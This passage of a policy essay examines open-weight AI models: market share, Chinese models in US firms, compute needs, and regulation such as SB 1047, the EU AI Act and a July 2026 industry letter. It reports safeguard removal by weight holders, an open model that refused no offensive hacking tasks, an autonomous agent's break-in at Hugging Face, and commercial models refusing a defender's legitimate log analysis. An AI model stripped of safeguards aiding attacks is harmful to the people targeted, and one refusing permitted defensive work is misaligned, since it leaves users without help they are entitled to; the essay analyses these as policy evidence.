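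Share of tokens also differs from share of revenue. If open models cost a sixth as much as closed ones, a 20 percent share of tokens brings in only about 4 percent of revenue, which fits what Nagle and Yue found. At the same price ratio, even a 69 percent share of tokens would bring in only about 27 percent of revenue. Closed developers can therefore keep most of the revenue that pays for their next models even if they lose most of the traffic.

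To understand why customers paid more than they seemed to need to, Nagle and Yue looked for cases where someone had used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and better on standard tests. They calculated that switching would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. They then scaled this up to the whole market, using an estimate of its size from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, and their preferred figure was $24.8 billion.

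That figure should be treated with caution because it extrapolates from one service's customers to a market more than a hundred times larger. It also counts as waste any spending on benefits that test scores don't measure. A company may prefer a closed model because it trusts the supplier, has already built its software around the model or doesn't want a Chinese one. Nagle and Yue list such reasons but can't separate their effects. Mozilla's survey suggests that the work of running open models may be another reason. Open models reached production, meaning use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17 percent of developers complained that open models performed too poorly, while 24 percent named maintenance and 23 percent the difficulty of deployment, work that a closed service includes in its price.

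The download records cover the longest period and provide the most evidence about concentration. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Their share then collapsed as volunteers and small groups began adapting models. Longpre and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. The index is 0.5 when two developers split the market equally and 0.1 when ten do. It fell sharply but started rising again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14 percent of recent downloads.

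Model adaptations followed a similar pattern. The ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, an appeal for more American open models, reports that Llama's share of newly adapted language models fell from nearly half in late 2024 to 15 percent in 2025, while Qwen's passed 40 percent. Open release changed who could compete, but a few developers still get most of the attention.

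### American companies on Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), they reported that Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so a survey of spending on AI models would miss this use.

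Newcomers also benefited. Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor competes with products from OpenAI and Anthropic, could sell its own model, Composer 2, without training one from scratch. An independent developer discovered that Anysphere had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's technology, according to *House investigating Airbnb over Chinese AI models* (2026).

The chairs compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models would also take years and cost taxpayers billions. The investigation's own evidence suggests a quicker switch, since DoorDash estimated six months to replace one model that it had embedded in a larger system. A company that has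 the weights can also keep running the old model until the new one is ready.

Their argument is stronger for future models. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that state funds and subsidized compute are helping Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Meta's users had already learned that a developer can stop releasing weights whenever it likes. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) presents American businesses as choosing between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, which implies that the Chinese releases gave them an option they would otherwise have lacked.

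### Running a trillion parameters

A computer that runs a model normally holds all its parameters in fast memory, so the memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes that store each one. At two bytes each, a common format, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to one byte cuts this to 1,000 gigabytes, and rounding to half a byte cuts it to 500, usually with some loss of accuracy.

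A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of such memory. The trillion-parameter model therefore needs four servers at two bytes per parameter, two at one byte and one at half a byte. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot stores at about half a byte each, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. They take up about 1,400 gigabytes and so need three servers, before counting the memory for users' conversations. K3.1 Pro, which is the same size, uses only about 104 billion parameters at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This saves calculation but not much memory, because the next piece of text may need different parameters.

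An enthusiast can run Moonshot's earlier trillion-parameter models on two $10,000 Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Willison. A business with thousands of customers needs servers, which cost money even when idle. Suppose a set of servers costs $50 an hour. A business that keeps them busy 5 percent of the time pays $1,000 for each hour of useful work, while a cloud company that shares them among many customers and keeps them busy half the time pays $100. Renting a large open model therefore usually makes sense, even though downloading it is free.

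Most downloads are of much smaller models. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. A model with 406 million parameters takes up less than a gigabyte and fits on a phone. Widder and colleagues are right that the largest models leave users dependent on somebody's servers, though users can choose whose servers to use and can run small models without any.

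### The chips behind the Chinese models

Training is harder to move than hosting. The United States restricts sales of the best Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese developers got around this by renting chips in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad.

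Chinese chips may make up some of the loss. Huawei has adapted its systems to run K3.1 Pro, and TechNode has reported that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips. But if Moonshot's estimate is right, the supply of open models to Airbnb and Anysphere depends on Washington's decisions about chips. This supports the view that whoever controls compute controls AI, though here the control belongs to a government, and American chip makers and cloud companies lose business as a result.

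### Pythia, LAION and OLMo

The Chinese developers withhold their training data, as Meta does. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79 percent of downloads up to 2022 but about 39 percent in 2025. Non-profits and universities have produced many of the best-known fully open models and data sets, but they relied on others for compute.

EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided the compute. EleutherAI published the training data, the order in which the models saw it and copies of each model from 154 points during training. Researchers can use these to find out when a model memorized a particular passage, which they can't do with K3.1 Pro, though Pythia is far too weak to compete with current chatbots.

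LAION, a German non-profit, published links to almost six billion captioned images in 2022, with money from Stability AI. Stable Diffusion was trained on this collection, using compute worth about $600,000. Longpre and colleagues date the sharp fall in concentration to the period after the model's release, when thousands of people began making their own versions. Because the list of links was public, Stanford researchers were able to discover in late 2023 that some led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version the next year.

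The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has come closest to making a fully open model that people would choose for its quality. It trained the first OLMo partly on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, and OLMo 2 32B on Google's cloud. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 chips. That is almost 1.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2's open models, about half of it from Nvidia.

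The ATOM Project, whose supporters include Ai2's chief executive, called the reasoning version of Olmo 3 the best fully open model ever made. It has 32 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has almost ninety times as many. The open-weight leaders that Raschka names all come from companies, which suggests that the developers competing at the top are still not the ones publishing everything.

### Can public supercomputers replace the large companies?

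Switzerland has tried to do without corporate sponsors. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, and its training text covers more than a thousand languages. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once. Before fine-tuning, it scored about as well as the similar-sized Llama 3.1, which was then over a year old. Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecoms company, hosts it for Swiss businesses.

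No cloud company or sponsor could set conditions on Apertus or withdraw support halfway through. To that extent, public supercomputers answer the claim that even the most open AI depends on large companies. They still need chips, which Switzerland bought from Nvidia, although LUMI's come from its rival AMD. But a chip maker has little say over what people train on chips it has already sold, so this dependence gives it less power than a cloud company or sponsor would have.

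Scale is the bigger obstacle. Scientists in other fields also need machines like Alps, whereas a company can devote a data center to training one model after another. In 2025 the ATOM Project estimated that leading in open models would take several clusters of at least 10,000 H100-class chips. Each cluster would have more than twice as many chips as Apertus used.

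## The fight over restricting open weights

In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). No government could do that to Kimi K3, because everyone who has downloaded its weights can keep running it.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that open release had done more good than harm so far, but that some models likely to arrive soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They worried most about models that could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They favored keeping such models closed because of the limits of a developer's safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or put a filter in front of it, but someone who holds the weights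 can remove both protections, or fine-tune the model to be more dangerous, without the developer seeing it.

They also doubted that the lessons of ordinary software apply to AI models. Publishing code usually helps defenders, because once somebody finds a bug, programmers can often fix it quickly and send out an update. A flaw in a model is harder to fix, and nobody can force people who have the old version to replace it with a safer one.

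Seger and colleagues proposed other ways to get some of the benefits of openness. A developer could release a model in stages, give researchers deeper access through a special interface, or let vetted partners download it. These options would help a university that studies models, but would do little for a start-up that wants to stop depending on its supplier. The developer would also still decide who gets access. Seger and colleagues recognised that developers might favour outsiders who served their interests, and suggested that an independent body choose instead. They came close to agreeing with Widder and colleagues about power, since they expected open release to spread control over applications while the most advanced research stayed with the few laboratories that had enough compute and talent.

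### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what would happen without them. A chatbot that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if Wikipedia explains it too. Suppose hackers would break into 100 companies next year without an open model and 130 with it, but defenders using the model would prevent 20 of those 130 break-ins. The marginal risk is then 10 break-ins. Several of the 25 co-authors worked for organizations that release or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, but anyone can use the method, and its results can count against openness.

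It has six steps. The first three describe the world without open models: who might do what, how much of it already happens, and how well existing defences work. In one of the two worked examples, attackers search for software weaknesses automatically, which they could already do with fuzzers, tools that feed a program strange inputs until it breaks. Defenders have to worry about every weakness because an attacker needs only one, but they can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report bugs, and layer their defences so that one weakness doesn't expose everything.

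The fourth step requires evidence that open models add to the harm. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had used an open model to find weaknesses automatically, and they rated the marginal risk as low. Open models have improved a great deal since then. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, though nobody was defending the network. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models.

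The institute's 2026 results are close to the six-to-seven-month gap that Epoch AI found in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a test on Firefox with GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cybersecurity index in October 2026. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned those fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

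Equally capable closed models were already on sale, but people can use an open model without supervision. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The provider of a closed model can refuse requests or ban users, but it can't always tell whom to ban, because a security engineer and a criminal may both ask the model to look for weaknesses in the same program. Open models therefore add some risk, but nobody knows how much. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

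The fifth step is to assess how easily people can defend themselves against the added risk. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to use AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the agent had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models rejected the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials left its systems.

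The Decoder points out that Hugging Face has a business interest in presenting open models as indispensable. The incident is still good evidence that open models can help defenders, because the company had tried the commercial models first. But closed developers could also solve the problem by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer filters, and Hugging Face writes that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. When it published its account, it didn't know whether the attacker had used an open or a closed model.

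Defenders also have the months before open models catch up, which AISI describes as preparation time. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models can exploit them. A shorter gap leaves less time for this, and the Firefox result shows how little time there can be once a fix is public.

The low 2024 rating for the marginal risk of cyberattacks was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and would use them. The capability gap supports that assumption, but a better model is no use to a defender whose requests it rejects. The marginal risk has probably risen since then, and the low rating is out of date. It is unknown whether the risk now outweighs the help to defenders. Kapoor and colleagues already found a considerable marginal risk in 2024 for sexual images of real people made without their consent, with no good defence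 in sight.

Analysts can't use the method to decide how much risk a given benefit is worth, or to count harms that nobody has thought of. It can also mislead them when they use it repeatedly. If they compare each open model only with the previous one, every release seems to add little risk, however large the total increase becomes.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics suspected that the talk of danger was a way to get rid of competitors. Andrew Ng, founder of DeepLearning.AI and head of a fund that invests in AI start-ups, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. The venture investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, a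 cause that both Baptists and bootleggers supported. In his account, sincere believers gave cover to executives who wanted a government-protected cartel.

Regulation can favor large or closed developers in two ways. First, compliance costs weigh more on small companies. A $2 million audit takes 0.02 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 20 percent at one that earns $10 million. Second, a rule can require something that only closed developers can do, such as cutting off a user who misuses the model. Lawmakers can deal with the cost by exempting small companies, but that doesn't help an open developer with a duty it can't carry out.

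Ng and Andreessen also had money at stake, since cheap open models help the start-ups they invest in. A company that profits from warning about a danger may still be right about it.

Mozilla argued that governments need not choose between safety and competition. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from October 2023, granted that people can misuse open models but said the same is true of closed ones. It argued that openness makes AI safer by letting independent researchers examine the models, and that it lowers the barriers for new companies. It also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power, harming both safety and competition. Ng signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The safety argument faces the problem that Heartbleed exposed, and it is weakest for dangers that outsiders can find but can't fix.

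### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that tested the claim that AI regulation serves large companies. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, so no small company would have had to comply for a model of its own. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or an attack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

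After amendments, the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, and used enough compute, became responsible for the result. Below those thresholds, the original developer kept some responsibility. If a criminal had spent $100,000 turning a Llama model into a hacking tool, Meta might have had to show it had taken reasonable care before the release. This was the open developers' best objection, because OpenAI could watch for such fine-tuning on its own service and Meta had no way to monitor copies people had downloaded.

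Meta, Ng, Andreessen's firm and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed the bill. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent joint criticisms. Google and OpenAI sold closed models and should have welcomed the bill if it protected them, but they also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

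Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A law that addressed his objection would have applied to more small developers.

A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. Its main duties apply to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish their safety policies. Developers must also report serious incidents, but they have no shutdown duty. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, as SB 1047 would have done. This addresses the shortage of compute that Widder and colleagues describe, though the plan does not itself supply any compute.

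### The European Union's exemption

European negotiators were close to agreeing on rules for general-purpose models in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Mistral, a Paris start-up then known for its open-weight models, had lobbied for the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. One of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

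The AI Act kept binding rules but exempted open-source models from some of them. Developers of these models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators and customers, but they must still follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of California's figure. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded this threshold. Developers of such models have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. According to guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who fine-tunes a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

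The same guidelines deny the exemption to licences that restrict who may use a model. Llama's user threshold rules it out, and the revenue threshold on Muse Spark Open probably rules that model out too. So the rule favours small developers and standard licences over the largest company that calls its models open.

On 26 February 2024, after the member states had approved the text of the EU's AI Act but before Parliament voted on it, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million and sell Mistral's new top model, Mistral Large, through its cloud. The model's weights were closed, so the Act's open-source exemption did not apply to it. Some members of the European Parliament, who had heard that softer rules would protect a European champion, felt misled. However, the investment was small, and in May the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided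 that the deal did not qualify for a merger investigation. The deal shows that Mistral wanted to reach customers through a large company, but not that Microsoft controlled it.

### The July 2026 letter

US policy moved from monitoring open models to promoting them. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported to President Biden that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to keep monitoring their marginal risk and to be ready to act. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated American open models as a way to spread American influence and left developers to decide whether to release them.

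Kimi K3 disrupted this in July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers, and a year earlier the Commerce Department had considered putting several on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face, replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

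The signatories argue that open weights create rivalry among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. They write that this lowers prices and lets customers avoid depending on one provider. They admit that nobody can recall a released model, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to widen access to compute, invest in shared data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They don't ask for antitrust enforcement, and no signatory promises to release anything.

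Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open models could raise sales of Nvidia's chips. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy. They included Google, OpenAI and Amazon, but also EleutherAI and DoorDash, which uses Chinese models. Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing, since they could keep their best models closed.

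Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a separate statement that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

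Amodei agreed with many of the letter's claims about competition. He disagreed that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and gave biology as the most likely exception. An attacker with a capable enough model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Hugging Face's success with a log file is not evidence about biological attacks.

Anthropic would profit from some of its proposals. Limits on chips and distillation would slow the companies that sell the cheapest alternatives to Claude. Even identical tests could favour closed models, because a tester who assumes that users will strip out an open model's safeguards has to judge it on everything it can do, while a closed model can pass because its filters work. The stricter standard for open models would reflect a real difference in risk, but closed developers would still benefit from it.

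### The White House framework

On 4 August the White House showed companies a voluntary plan for testing advanced models during the 30 days before their release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the plan covered only closed models and included a statement that nothing in it restricted open models after release. Because it relied on cooperation, the plan could do little about Chinese developers anyway. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The exemption therefore mattered mainly to American developers of open models, who could avoid a review that their closed competitors were expected to accept.

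The White House framework for testing AI models may not have left out open models for long. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were already considering extending it to them. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing *WIRED*, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the best models. Outsiders couldn't check this because the government had not published the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details.

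The secrecy of the review framework supports the charge of regulatory capture better than SB 1047 did. According to an article on the AI Now Institute's website, only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, could see the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Without seeing the rules, a start-up can't prepare to be tested under them, even if they are sensible.

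The US government has not banned Chinese models either. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans.

### What competition regulators said, and who gains

In July 2024, staff at the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had supported part of the letter's argument, writing that open-weight models could reduce costs and give consumers more choice. In 2023 they had warned of "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a company attracts users with openness and then ends that openness once they depend on it. Meta's closing of Muse Spark resembled this, although its users could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek.

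The CMA wanted open and closed models to coexist, but in April 2024 its main concern was the companies around the models. It counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and feared that these companies could restrict access to compute or steer customers towards their own AI. The July letter omits this concern.

The rules under discussion would help and hurt different companies:

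| Rule | Who would gain | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | American developers, above all those selling closed models | Businesses that use Chinese models, and the American companies that host them |
| Limits on chips and distillation | American developers | Chinese developers, and Nvidia through lost sales |
| Mandatory tests for all capable models | Closed developers whose safeguards hold | Open developers whose safeguards users can remove |
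| US testing exemption for open models | Meta and other American open developers | Closed developers that accept the review |
| EU exemption for open-source models | Smaller developers with standard licences | Closed developers, which must write more documentation |

Large companies are on both sides of the fight, and some change sides from one rule to the next. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 alongside Meta and signed the July letter, yet a ban on Chinese models would have removed some of its cheapest competitors. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule would prevent attacks or lower prices. Regulators would learn more by testing whether attackers do better with an open model than with the tools they already have, and by checking what customers pay after a model is released.
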